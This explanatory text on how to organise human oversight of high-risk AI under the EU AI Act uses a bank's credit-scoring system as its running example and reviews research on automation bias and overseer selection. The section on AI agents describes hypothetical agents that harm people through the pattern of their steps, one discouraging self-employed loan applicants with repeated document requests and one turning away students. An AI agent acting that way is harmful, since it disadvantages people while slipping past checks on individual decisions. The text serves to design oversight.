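Specifying which process the person oversees resolves part of the disagreement. The bank's system produces recommendations without the credit officer, so she stands outside that process and can override its output. She is indispensable only to the loan decision. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on how the process is defined. In their example, a car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route, so the driver is indispensable to the first function but stands outside the second and can override it. Since Article 14 concerns oversight of the AI system rather than of the loan, the credit officer can qualify even under their definition, provided she is prepared to monitor the system as well as process its recommendations.

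The bank would assign the role differently under the two readings. Its 1,000 hours of review a month would take eight officers 125 hours each. Under the broader reading, all eight are overseers, and each must meet the four criteria in Article 26(2). The bank might then consider the job done even though nobody is looking for patterns or has the power to stop the system.

Under the narrower reading, the bank has not assigned oversight until it explicitly gives somebody that task. But it might then conclude that Article 26(2) does not cover the eight officers, who are the only people who read an applicant's file before the bank refuses her. The safest course is to treat the officers as overseers of individual recommendations and appoint a separate monitor who can stop the system.

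Gaube and colleagues similarly separate a task, such as deciding on loans with an AI system, from its oversight, which they divide into at least three layers. At the bank, the credit officers would correct individual recommendations (real-time oversight). A monitor would study thousands of recommendations together and ask the software company to retrain the system if its accuracy declined (systemic oversight). A compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties (compliance oversight).

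One person can take part in both a task and its oversight. In their medical example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool also oversees it when she overrides a false result and reports the pattern to others. Baum and Laux co-wrote the framework with many others, so it does not independently support their view, but they too recommend an independent overseer at a higher layer when a frontline worker has both roles.

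Having more overseers can also lead each to rely on the others. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between its two designated overseers. The bank should therefore write down who may stop the system and who must respond when a credit officer reports a pattern.

Where a person stands in the process does not determine how independently she thinks. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who could have reached the same judgement without the system and people whose judgement depends on how the system represents the case. Their example is an intensive-care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that she perceives danger in its terms, even when she overrides it. A credit officer who has spent years looking at the score first may come to see applicants in the model's terms, and moving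 her from the credit desk to the monitoring desk would not make her a more independent check.

### Does review after the decision satisfy Article 14?

Laux left this question open while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted Article 14 to require that a thorough investigation be possible after an incident, but the final text refers only to oversight while the system is in use.

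That wording does not rule out a reviewer who checks decisions after they are made. A system that handles applications every day is still in use when the reviewer reads last month's refusals. Article 14(4)(d) also mentions reversing an output, which can happen only after the system has produced it. The draft European standard on human oversight includes retrospective review as one type of oversight.

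The purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks, and Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system or stop it. Baum and Laux observe that periodic review after decisions take effect changes the system's future behaviour, not the decision under review. A reviewer who can only write a report therefore has a weak claim to satisfy Article 14, though the claim is stronger if the reviewer can reopen cases and pause the system.

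Where the human should stand in the process depends largely on whether a later correction can undo the harm. An applicant who gets a credit card three weeks late has probably lost little, but one who needed a loan by Friday to keep her flat may have lost it. For loans like hers, review after the decision is unlikely to be enough by itself.

The software company may decide for the bank when a person must review refusals. If its instructions for use require a person to confirm each refusal before it takes effect, Article 26(1) prevents the bank from substituting a monthly review. Otherwise, the timing may remain unsettled for a while, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

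### Are the people who set the thresholds overseers?

Suppose the system recommends refusal for scores below 600, and 400 of the month's 10,000 applicants score between 600 and 619. Someone who raises the threshold to 620 changes the recommendation for all 400 to refusal. That is probably more recommendations than all the credit officers override in a month.

Laux acknowledges this influence and would decide case by case whether to count developers as overseers. He wants them to have some oversight duties if a system changes so much during use that the deployer's own oversight would be largely ineffective.

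Under Baum and Laux's more precise test, setting limits in advance can be what they call "anticipatory" corrective involvement if the limits concern a live system in a particular setting and the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. For instance, nobody can intervene in a car's emergency braking as it happens, but a person can adjust how sensitive the brakes are. A risk manager who examines the bank's refusals every month and adjusts the threshold may be overseeing the system, whereas an engineer who chooses the threshold before launch and then moves to another project has designed it.

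The second test is more useful for Article 26(2). If influence were enough to make someone an overseer, everyone who chose the training data would be one, and the bank would be responsible for the competence of engineers it does not employ. However, the risk manager has an obvious reason to think her own threshold is right, so somebody else should examine its effects too.

### Data protection law and meaningful involvement

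Under a related rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ..." if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

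Critics pointed out that a company might escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click a button. In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, responded that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Laux). They said the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A credit officer who may not approve a loan against the recommendation fails this test, even if she signs every letter. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

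The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and passed them to lenders, who decided whether to grant loans. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore does not necessarily keep the earlier steps outside Article 22. The judgment matters most to a bank that buys scores from another company. If the bank runs the system itself, the main question is whether its own officers have real influence.

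Neither the Working Party nor the Court set a minimum share of cases in which people must disagree with the system, and such a figure would mean little without a count of the system's wrong recommendations.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act can protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because Article 14 requires effective oversight while the wording of Article 22 seems to require only a human presence. The regulators' test and *SCHUFA* make that difference smaller than the two texts suggest.

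A well-equipped monitor might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but most applicants would still receive a decision in which no human took part. Article 22 of the GDPR would then apply, and the bank would need one of its exceptions. The same is true if a human reviews decisions only after they are made. The bank's decisions stay outside Article 22 only if the credit officer decides each case and her involvement is meaningful.

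### When the human cannot overturn the output

The bank's system remains high-risk even if an officer can overturn its recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Human involvement can matter to the exemption in Article 6(3), but only as evidence that the system's task is, for example, narrow or preparatory.

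Other provisions apply if the officer has no power to override the system. The software company is responsible under Article 14(4)(d) if the software prevents an override, and the bank is responsible under Article 26(2) if her manager does.

The European Commission's draft guidelines describe adequate human review for systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules because they only look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. These systems' findings may not change those decisions without "proper human review". Under the draft, this review should be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to weigh the system's finding together with the factors behind the original decision, and the system has to flag a discrepancy and provide information about it. The bank could borrow this standard for its own reviewers, although it is not a test for oversight under Article 14.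 The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft, so the final wording may differ.

### When an AI agent takes many steps between checks

So far, the bank's system has produced one recommendation per application. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions that it plans itself. At the bank, an agent might request documents, contact employers, answer applicants' questions and then make the decision. If it takes 40 steps per application, that is 400,000 steps a month. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take more than 3,300 hours, over three times as long as the officers spend reviewing the applications.

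An officer who checks only final decisions would miss problems that arise earlier. Suppose the agent often asks self-employed applicants for one more document. Each request is reasonable, but many applicants give up after the fourth. The bank has discouraged a group of customers without refusing any of them, so the officer has no refusal to overturn.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, and the professor considers it her duty to supervise them. Baum and colleagues argue that checks on individual actions interfere with the autonomy that makes an agent useful, while checks on overall patterns may come too late.

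They propose that the person in charge also oversee the agent before it acts, by writing down the conditions under which it may work. This "normative agenda" typically has four kinds of content.

| Content of the agenda | An example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Decide applications accurately, and give this priority over speed |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Never contact an employer without the applicant's consent |
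| Considerations for cases that the rules do not settle | Irregular income is not in itself a sign of unreliability |
| Triggers for handing over to a person | A third request for documents, or any planned refusal |

After a period of use, the overseer reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. In the bank's case, she might find that many self-employed applicants give up after the second request, and lower the trigger. Anticipatory oversight still needs people who can respond when the agent hands over a case. It also needs technical means of making the agent follow the agenda, such as training or software that blocks forbidden actions, because a written agenda does not control the agent by itself.

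Baum and colleagues think this approach is compatible with Article 14. In their view, the agenda is mainly the deployer's responsibility under Article 26, and the provider is responsible for a design that makes the agenda workable. It is unclear whether a bank that writes an agenda would "substantially modify" the system and so take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

Their account covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents, and they write that it would need further work to cover an institution. At a bank, the head of lending, the lawyers and the risk department may want different things in the agenda, and somebody would have to decide between them. They also recognise that written agendas and regular inspections could become a show of control that changes nothing.

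Other researchers doubt that the AI Act suits agents at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that its approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. The paper adds that some agents may not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 would not apply to them.

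The bank probably could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work among several agents. Under the draft classification guidelines, the European Commission would treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that only collected documents would be high-risk too if its work fed into the credit decision.

### If no position gives the human real influence

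The bank may find that its officers have too little time to judge individual cases, its monitor cannot see the relevant errors and its reviewers step in too late. Appointing an overseer anyway would create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. It would also fail to satisfy the AI Act, because a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee does not meet Article 14(1), whoever the bank appoints.

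The bank can still change the process. It could delay refusals for a day so that a monitor has time to stop them, or limit the system to part of the work. Suppose the system recommends approving 7,000 of the 10,000 applications and refusing the rest. If the bank approved the 7,000 automatically, its officers could spend their 1,000 hours on the 3,000 recommended refusals, which would give them 20 minutes instead of six to check whether each refusal was wrong. Some of the automatic approvals would also be wrong, and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. The bank would therefore need to check a sample of the automatic approvals, and Article 22 would apply to them if they significantly affected the applicants.

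If no redesign works, the remaining option is to avoid using the system for these decisions. Baum and colleagues reach the same conclusion about high-risk agents. They think agents already in use probably do not meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight, and that if such oversight is necessary, organisations should wait to use agents until they do.

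## Choosing who holds the role

Once the bank has found a point in the process where a person can have real influence, it has to choose an overseer. It could give the role to the credit officers who use the system, appoint a dedicated overseer who decides no loans, set up a unit outside the lending department, or hire an outside body such as an audit firm. Any of these could meet the four criteria in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which do not include independence.

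| | Credit officer | Dedicated overseer in the lending department | Separate unit, such as one in the risk department | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of lending | High, including details about the applicant | High if she used to be a credit officer | Mixed | General, with little knowledge of local customers |
| Knowledge of the system | Sees its outputs one at a time | Can study patterns | Can employ a statistician | Potentially high, but depends on access |
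| Independence | Low | Low, because she reports to the head of lending | Medium | High on paper, lower if the bank chooses and pays it |
| Incentives | To finish files quickly | To avoid trouble with colleagues | To find faults, but also to keep the bank's costs down | To keep the contract |
| Cost | Lowest, because she reads the files anyway | One salary | Several salaries | Fees, and staff time to explain the system |

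These are informed guesses about a typical bank. The main difficulty is that people who know lending tend not to be independent of the lending department, because most of them learned to judge loan applications by working there.

### Professionals who oversee the system they use

When an AI system helps a professional make decisions, the overseer will typically be that professional, according to AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), a blog post from a Dutch research consortium. This is cheap, and it gives the task to someone who can get information the system lacks. Suppose a hospital's system interprets a blood test as a sign of heart damage. Unlike someone who only reads the system's logs, the doctor can ask the patient what he did the day before and learn that he ran a marathon.

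The AI Act classes systems that help judges apply the law as high-risk, so a court that uses one needs overseers. Its own judges are the obvious choice, and they seem as well suited as any professional to overseeing a system they use. They know the law, usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and have more protection from outside pressure than almost any employee.

In *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026), the legal researcher Isabella Banks assesses the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases of judges who oversee an AI system by reviewing every output and deciding whether to follow, disregard or override it. She concludes that oversight is too big a task for these judges alone. She proposes involving judges in a different way, which she argues would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

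Judges, like credit officers who divide files among themselves, can miss errors that have a common cause. Suppose a system suggests compensation for injury claims and gets one in 200 wrong because it misreads a certain kind of pension. A judge who hears 30 claims a month will come across the error about once every seven months, and will probably treat it as an oddity. A hundred such judges will come across it 15 times a month, but the common cause will probably go unnoticed unless somebody puts their observations together.

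Judges may also use their discretion differently. If one judge overrides a third of the system's suggestions and a colleague overrides none, two people with similar injuries could get quite different sums. The court would then lose some of the consistency that may have been its reason for buying the system. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes Banks's doctoral project, raises this risk. It also says that courts are a difficult place to experiment with better arrangements, because a failed experiment can harm the people whose cases the court is deciding.

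The overseer may also have limited control over the system. A judge can ignore a suggestion, but she usually cannot retrain the system or withdraw it from other courtrooms. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, partly because they may lack full control over these systems. The paper proposes dedicated oversight bodies to handle both the system's design and the review of its outputs.

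Such a body could itself threaten judicial independence. If a ministry of justice ran it and could see which judges overrode the system most often, some judges might start to conform. The courts could reduce this risk by running the body themselves and giving it power over the software but not over judges' careers.

A bank has no judicial independence to protect, but its credit officers face the other problems too, and they have less job security than judges and a stronger reason to hurry. They may also have shaped the system they are supposed to check. If the bank's system was trained on years of decisions by officers who were too harsh on self-employed applicants, its refusals of such applicants will look correct to those officers. At the 2025 workshop, which Banks ran with Jacqueline Kernahan of Delft University of Technology, participants played developers, users and people affected by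 two systems, one in healthcare and one in welfare. After learning what had happened in the real cases, they observed that both systems seemed to reinforce the biases of the people assigned to check them.

A workshop discussion is weak evidence that this happens often. However, the European Commission has run a large experiment on a closely related question.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

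The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination when an AI system gives biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a three-stage experiment.

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants for jobs and loans. The researchers measured how well they would do in a job by giving them five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They measured how well they would repay a loan by lending each person 100 points, which grew to 300, and letting the person decide how many to send back.

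The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. The "fair" systems used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" systems also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. No AI advice was given to 460 of the professionals, while 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 from a generic one. The researchers warned those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so a banker earned more if the borrower had sent back more points.

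The advice had little effect on most individual choices. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair systems than the discriminatory ones. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever system gave it.

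Yet the advice changed which groups were successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair systems, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic systems, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. A weak influence on each choice was therefore enough to reverse the gender bias.

The professionals were also more likely to choose applicants from groups they had earlier said they preferred. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These stated preferences made about the same difference with a fair system, a generic system or no system. The AI therefore influenced choices separately from people's prejudices, without making those prejudices stronger or weaker. Someone who prefers men will often agree with advice that favours men, whether or not they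 trust the system.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, the failure that Article 14(4)(b) warns about. But that should not reassure a bank much, because its officers could reject nearly half of the system's advice and still pass on its discrimination.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held small workshops with them. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They believed they were better than an AI system at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well.

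Further workshops brought in 14 experts on fairness in AI and eight Commission policymakers. The study's main recommendation is to stop relying on individual overseers and build a system of oversight around them. This system would review overrides as well as the AI's outputs, and monitor the results of decisions that people and AI make together. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the study, adds that overseers should be able to justify their overrides and see data on their own performance and biases. The researchers also suggest looking for ways to base overrides on things that only a person can judge. At the bank, an applicant's explanation for a three-month gap in her income would be a good reason to override a refusal, but a general feeling that she is reliable would not.

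### What the experiment implies for selection

Professional experience did not guarantee that people would resist discriminatory advice. Of the professionals in the study, 94% had a university education, 44% had more than five years' experience and 55% often used decision support systems at work. They would probably look like strong candidates for the role. The bank should therefore look for evidence that a candidate can spot unfair recommendations, rather than infer this ability from her CV.

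Asking candidates about their preferences would not be enough. In the experiment, 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, but those who worked without AI favoured women overall. Stated preferences did help to predict individual choices, but unlike job candidates, these professionals had nothing to lose by being frank. A better method might be to give each candidate loan files in which some applicants appear twice, with the same finances but different names and nationalities, and see whether she treats both versions alike.

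A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues also recommends diversity among decision-makers. If officers tend to favour applicants like themselves, a mixed team should be less biased on average than a uniform one, but this does not protect an applicant whose file goes to a single officer. Suppose half of the officers approve 75% of German applicants and 65% of Italians with equally good finances, and the other half do the reverse. The bank's overall approval rate is 70% for both groups, so its statistics look fair, but each applicant's chances depend on which officer decides. Diversity helps more if officers with different backgrounds review the same refusals, or if the bank compares their decisions and asks them to explain the differences.

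If, as the interviews suggest, overseers put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, choosing fair-minded people is not enough. The bank also has to make clear that preventing discrimination is part of the job, or choose someone who does not answer to the managers responsible for lending targets.

The experiment compared AI systems, not kinds of overseer, so it provides no direct evidence of how well any of this would work or that a separate unit would have done better than the bankers. Participants also earned money for choosing profitable applicants, not for catching discrimination. That incentive is quite realistic for a credit officer but less so for someone whose main task is to protect applicants.

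The task was also artificial. A real credit officer usually decides whether one applicant meets the bank's standards, while the participants had to choose between two people. They had no file to investigate, could not call the applicant and would never face an appeal. Participants also had doubts about which characteristics the researchers had chosen and how the system presented its advice. Some may have clicked through the 12 pairs without much thought, which would pull the results towards 50%. A real overseer might take more care because someone's home is at stake, or less because she has already reviewed many files that day.

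The advice may also have been better than it would be in practice. The systems were trained on the same 528 applicants, and Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that, without a separate test group, they may have overestimated how well the systems would work on other people. So although most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, this is a weak argument for telling real credit officers to do so.

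### Overseers who decide no loans

A dedicated overseer has time to look for patterns because she doesn't also have to process applications. But if she works in the lending department, she works alongside the people whose decisions she questions, and the head of lending may write her appraisal. Moving her to the risk department would loosen those ties, and protection against dismissal would also help.

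An overseer who is independent of the lending business may still lack the skills for the role. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), industry practitioners report that compliance teams often lack the technical expertise to assess AI risks, while engineers may not fully understand the ethical and legal requirements. Several also said that the people assigned to oversight may have incentives to put business interests first. A bank that gives the job to its compliance department because the AI Act is a law may find that nobody there can read a calibration chart, which shows, for example, whether 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of repaying actually repay.

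A separate unit can combine skills that one person rarely has. The bank might pair a former credit officer with a statistician. If the system recommends refusing 3,000 of the month's 10,000 applications, the two could split a random sample of 300 of those files and spend 20 minutes reading each file. That would take 100 hours in total. If each works 125 hours a month, they would have 150 hours left to study patterns and follow up complaints from credit officers. But they would read only one in ten of the files recommended for refusal, so most applicants would still depend on the credit officer.

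The software company knows the system best, and its engineers could spot a technical fault sooner than anyone at the bank. But the company wants to keep selling the system, so it is a poor choice as the main judge of whether the system works. The bank should consult the company's engineers and appoint someone else to decide when to stop the system.

An audit firm or university team could be more independent than an employee, and might recognise a fault it had already seen at another lender. Article 26(2) does not require overseers to be employees, so a small savings bank that cannot afford a statistician could share one with nine others. Each bank would still have to make sure that the statistician had enough time and the authority to act on that bank's system. The banks would also need to arrange lawful access to loan files, and an outsider who visits once a quarter cannot stop refusals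 sent between visits.

A bank of this size would probably do best to combine the candidates. The two-person unit could act as the separate monitor alongside the credit officers and report directly to the board, and an outside reviewer could examine the unit's work once a year. The two extra salaries are small compared with the cost of the 1,000 hours a month that officers already spend reading the files. If the bank can afford only one addition, the unit is a better choice than the annual review because it can act while the system is running.

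Overseers may still rely on one another. At Banks and Kernahan's workshop, each group saw the limits of its own power but tended to assume that the others had more information and control, although all had received the same information.

### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act sets a minimum number of overseers only in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification. For example, if the law allows a stadium to use cameras to compare spectators' faces with a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception could therefore remove the second person in areas where a false match can lead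 to arrest or deportation.

Whether the law should require a third person, as Laux proposes, depends on which errors the rule is supposed to prevent.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5% (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). If they always make the same errors, it is 10%, because the second reviewer catches none of the first's errors. But requiring both to confirm a match also loses more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, two independent reviewers will lose 19% (1 − 0.9²).

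| Reviewers | False matches wrongly confirmed | True matches wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Two who must agree, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Two who must agree, correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two who must agree, identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Three deciding by majority, independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

These figures support Laux if the aim is overall accuracy. When true and false matches are equally common, two independent reviewers make exactly as many errors in total as one, because adding the second reviewer leads to equal numbers of true and false matches being rejected. Adding a third reviewer and deciding by majority vote would reduce both kinds of error.

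The Act has a narrower aim. According to Recital 73, in the copy published by DATUREX, a data protection firm in Dresden, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. Two independent reviewers who must agree let through fewer false matches than three who vote. Requiring two reviewers to agree is also more useful when false matches are common, which is likely if cameras scan a large crowd for a few people. If 900 out of 1,000 matches are false, one reviewer makes 100 errors, while two who must agree and three who vote each make 28. For the stadium, a second person may therefore be enough. A police force looking for a kidnapped child might prefer three, because missing a true match could be worse than briefly questioning the wrong person.

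In either case, the benefit depends on the reviewers making different errors, and the law does little to ensure that they do. Recital 73 allows both to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. If the operator says "that's him" and shows a colleague the screen, the two will probably make much the same errors. The stadium could choose a second reviewer who does not report to the first, and hide the first reviewer's answer and the system's confidence score from the second.

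It also needs a rule for disagreements. Article 14(5) requires confirmation by at least two people but does not limit how many the stadium may ask. Calling in a third person only when the first two disagree would produce the same results as a majority of three, with fewer reviews. But if the stadium kept asking until two people said yes, it would confirm about 5% of false matches with up to four independent reviewers and 26% with up to ten. It should therefore fix the number of reviewers in advance and record rejections as well as confirmations.

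## Training overseers and keeping their skill

Whoever the bank chooses as its overseer will need some preparation. A former credit officer knows lending but has never worked with this system, and a statistician who can read a calibration chart may not know that a ski instructor's income is seasonal. Either may also trust the system too much or too little, and expertise in lending or statistics does not necessarily prevent that.

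### Three kinds of competence

An overseer needs to know the subject well enough to do the work herself. At the bank, she must be able to judge a loan application without help. She also needs to know what data the system uses and what errors it typically makes. And she must be able to notice when she is agreeing with the system out of habit or dismissing it out of irritation.

Researchers call this last ability "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system will often be right, but she is complying with the system rather than relying on it appropriately.

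General suspicion does not meet the definition either. Suppose the system recommends refusing 3,000 applications, and 500 of them should not be refused. If the officers override 20% of the refusals at random, they correct 100 wrong ones and overturn 500 right ones. If a course makes them more suspicious and they override 30%, still at random, they correct 150 wrong ones and overturn 750 right ones. Their detection rate has risen from 20% to 30%, but they are no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

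A more detailed display can create the same illusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. But the added information only made them follow the AI more often. Because the AI was right in 75% of trials, they would have scored higher still by following it every time.

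The AI Act divides responsibility for the three kinds of competence between the software company and the bank.

| Competence | Example at the bank | The provider's duty | The deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the subject | Recognise that parental leave explains a gap in income | None | Assign someone who has the necessary competence (Article 26(2)) |
| In the system | Know that the score ignores income from abroad | Explain the system in the instructions and enable overseers to understand its limits and output (Articles 13 and 14(4)); train deployers where appropriate (Article 9(5)) | Ensure the necessary training and support (Article 26(2)) |
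| In one's own judgement | Notice that she has confirmed 60 refusals in a row | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Not mentioned, but arguably part of Article 26(2) |

### What the AI Omnibus changed in Article 4

Article 4 sets a more general duty of "AI literacy". It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and unlike Articles 14 and 26 it already applies. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the AI Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The new text adds that they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

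A bank that runs a sensible course will now probably comply with Article 4 even if some officers learn little from it. But the new sentence limits only the duty in Article 4. If two of the eight credit officers still cannot interpret the score after the course, the bank must not assign oversight to them once Article 26(2) applies.

AI literacy is also broader and shallower than competence to oversee. The Act defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A bank could teach all of that without mentioning its own credit model. However, the bank's literacy measures must take account of people's existing knowledge, the context of use and the people affected, so one general video for both cashiers and credit officers would fit the requirement poorly.

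More detail may come from the European Commission, which must publish practical examples of compliance, and from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states and must recommend common objectives for AI literacy.

### Why providers only have to enable awareness

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier could establish in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14(4)(b) is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain its inclusion. The Commission's 2021 draft already mentioned it. The European Parliament had warned in an opinion that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments, but the final recitals omit this explanation. The Act names no other bias, although overseers may also show algorithm aversion.

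Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act favours human autonomy, in that it seems to treat an overseer who wrongly rejects a recommendation as less of a problem than one who wrongly follows it. They also suggest that the Act's wording about awareness may be modest because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and what cures it.

The duty falls on providers because Article 14 follows EU product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product. This is a poor fit for automation bias, which depends on conditions that providers and deployers each partly control. A software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank controls the workload, the working environment and most of the training. An officer who knows she tends to agree with the system may still do so at the end of a long day.

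Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26(2) should oblige deployers, too, to enable awareness of automation bias, as far as they control its causes. They consider this reading plausible, but the Act does not state it. They also fear that providers will try to meet their own duty by just adding a paragraph to the manual. In their view, Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so it demands measures that actually make automation bias less likely.

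A software company could go too far and design the screen to make officers distrust the system. This would lower the company's risk of breaching Article 14(4)(b), but the bank and its applicants would suffer from the extra mistakes. For example, an officer might refuse a loan that the system had rightly recommended approving.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

Awareness is a state of mind, so an authority that suspects a breach has to infer it from other evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier think the occurrence of automation bias could serve as evidence, since the point of awareness is to prevent it. But a single wrong refusal that an officer confirmed proves little, because she may have read the file carefully and still made a mistake. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and preferably an experiment in which officers judge similar files with and without the system's recommendation. Running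 one after the event would be slow and expensive, and there is no standard test for automation bias.

It may also be unclear whether the system's output was wrong, and then nobody can say that the overseer was biased in accepting it. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider of hiring software treats a selection as fair if every group's success rate is at least 80% of the best group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The selection is unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer might reasonably dismiss the gap because the numbers are so small that selecting one man fewer would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the question.

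For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight. A psychologist could look at what the bank told its officers about automation bias, or at time stamps showing that someone had confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes. Laux and Ruschemeier would also like the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the measures expected of providers, and ideally of deployers, change with the evidence.

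### Experience in the subject helps, but only partly

Some of the clearest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

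Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the two groups performed almost equally well with correct suggestions, a hospital could have learned little from their everyday results about how differently they would handle wrong ones.

The difference is smaller in tutoring. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 76%. Experience therefore seems to help, and the bank has good reason to teach new officers lending before it gives them the system. But a bank that relied on experience alone would still let through many of the system's errors.

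### Warnings and explanations

The simplest form of training is a warning. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested one on 93 people, most of them students, who used an AI dashboard to select five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one for each job. One group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A second group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasons afterwards. A control group received only basic instructions.

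In the first task, participants who had read the warning opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. Yet they did not choose significantly better in either task. On average, they selected 4.39 of the five suitable applicants both times, while the control group selected 4.10 and then 4.46. They still rated their own decisions higher, at an average of 4.3 out of 5, against 3.7 in the control group. The notice about responsibility did not significantly affect how much participants checked or how accurately they chose.

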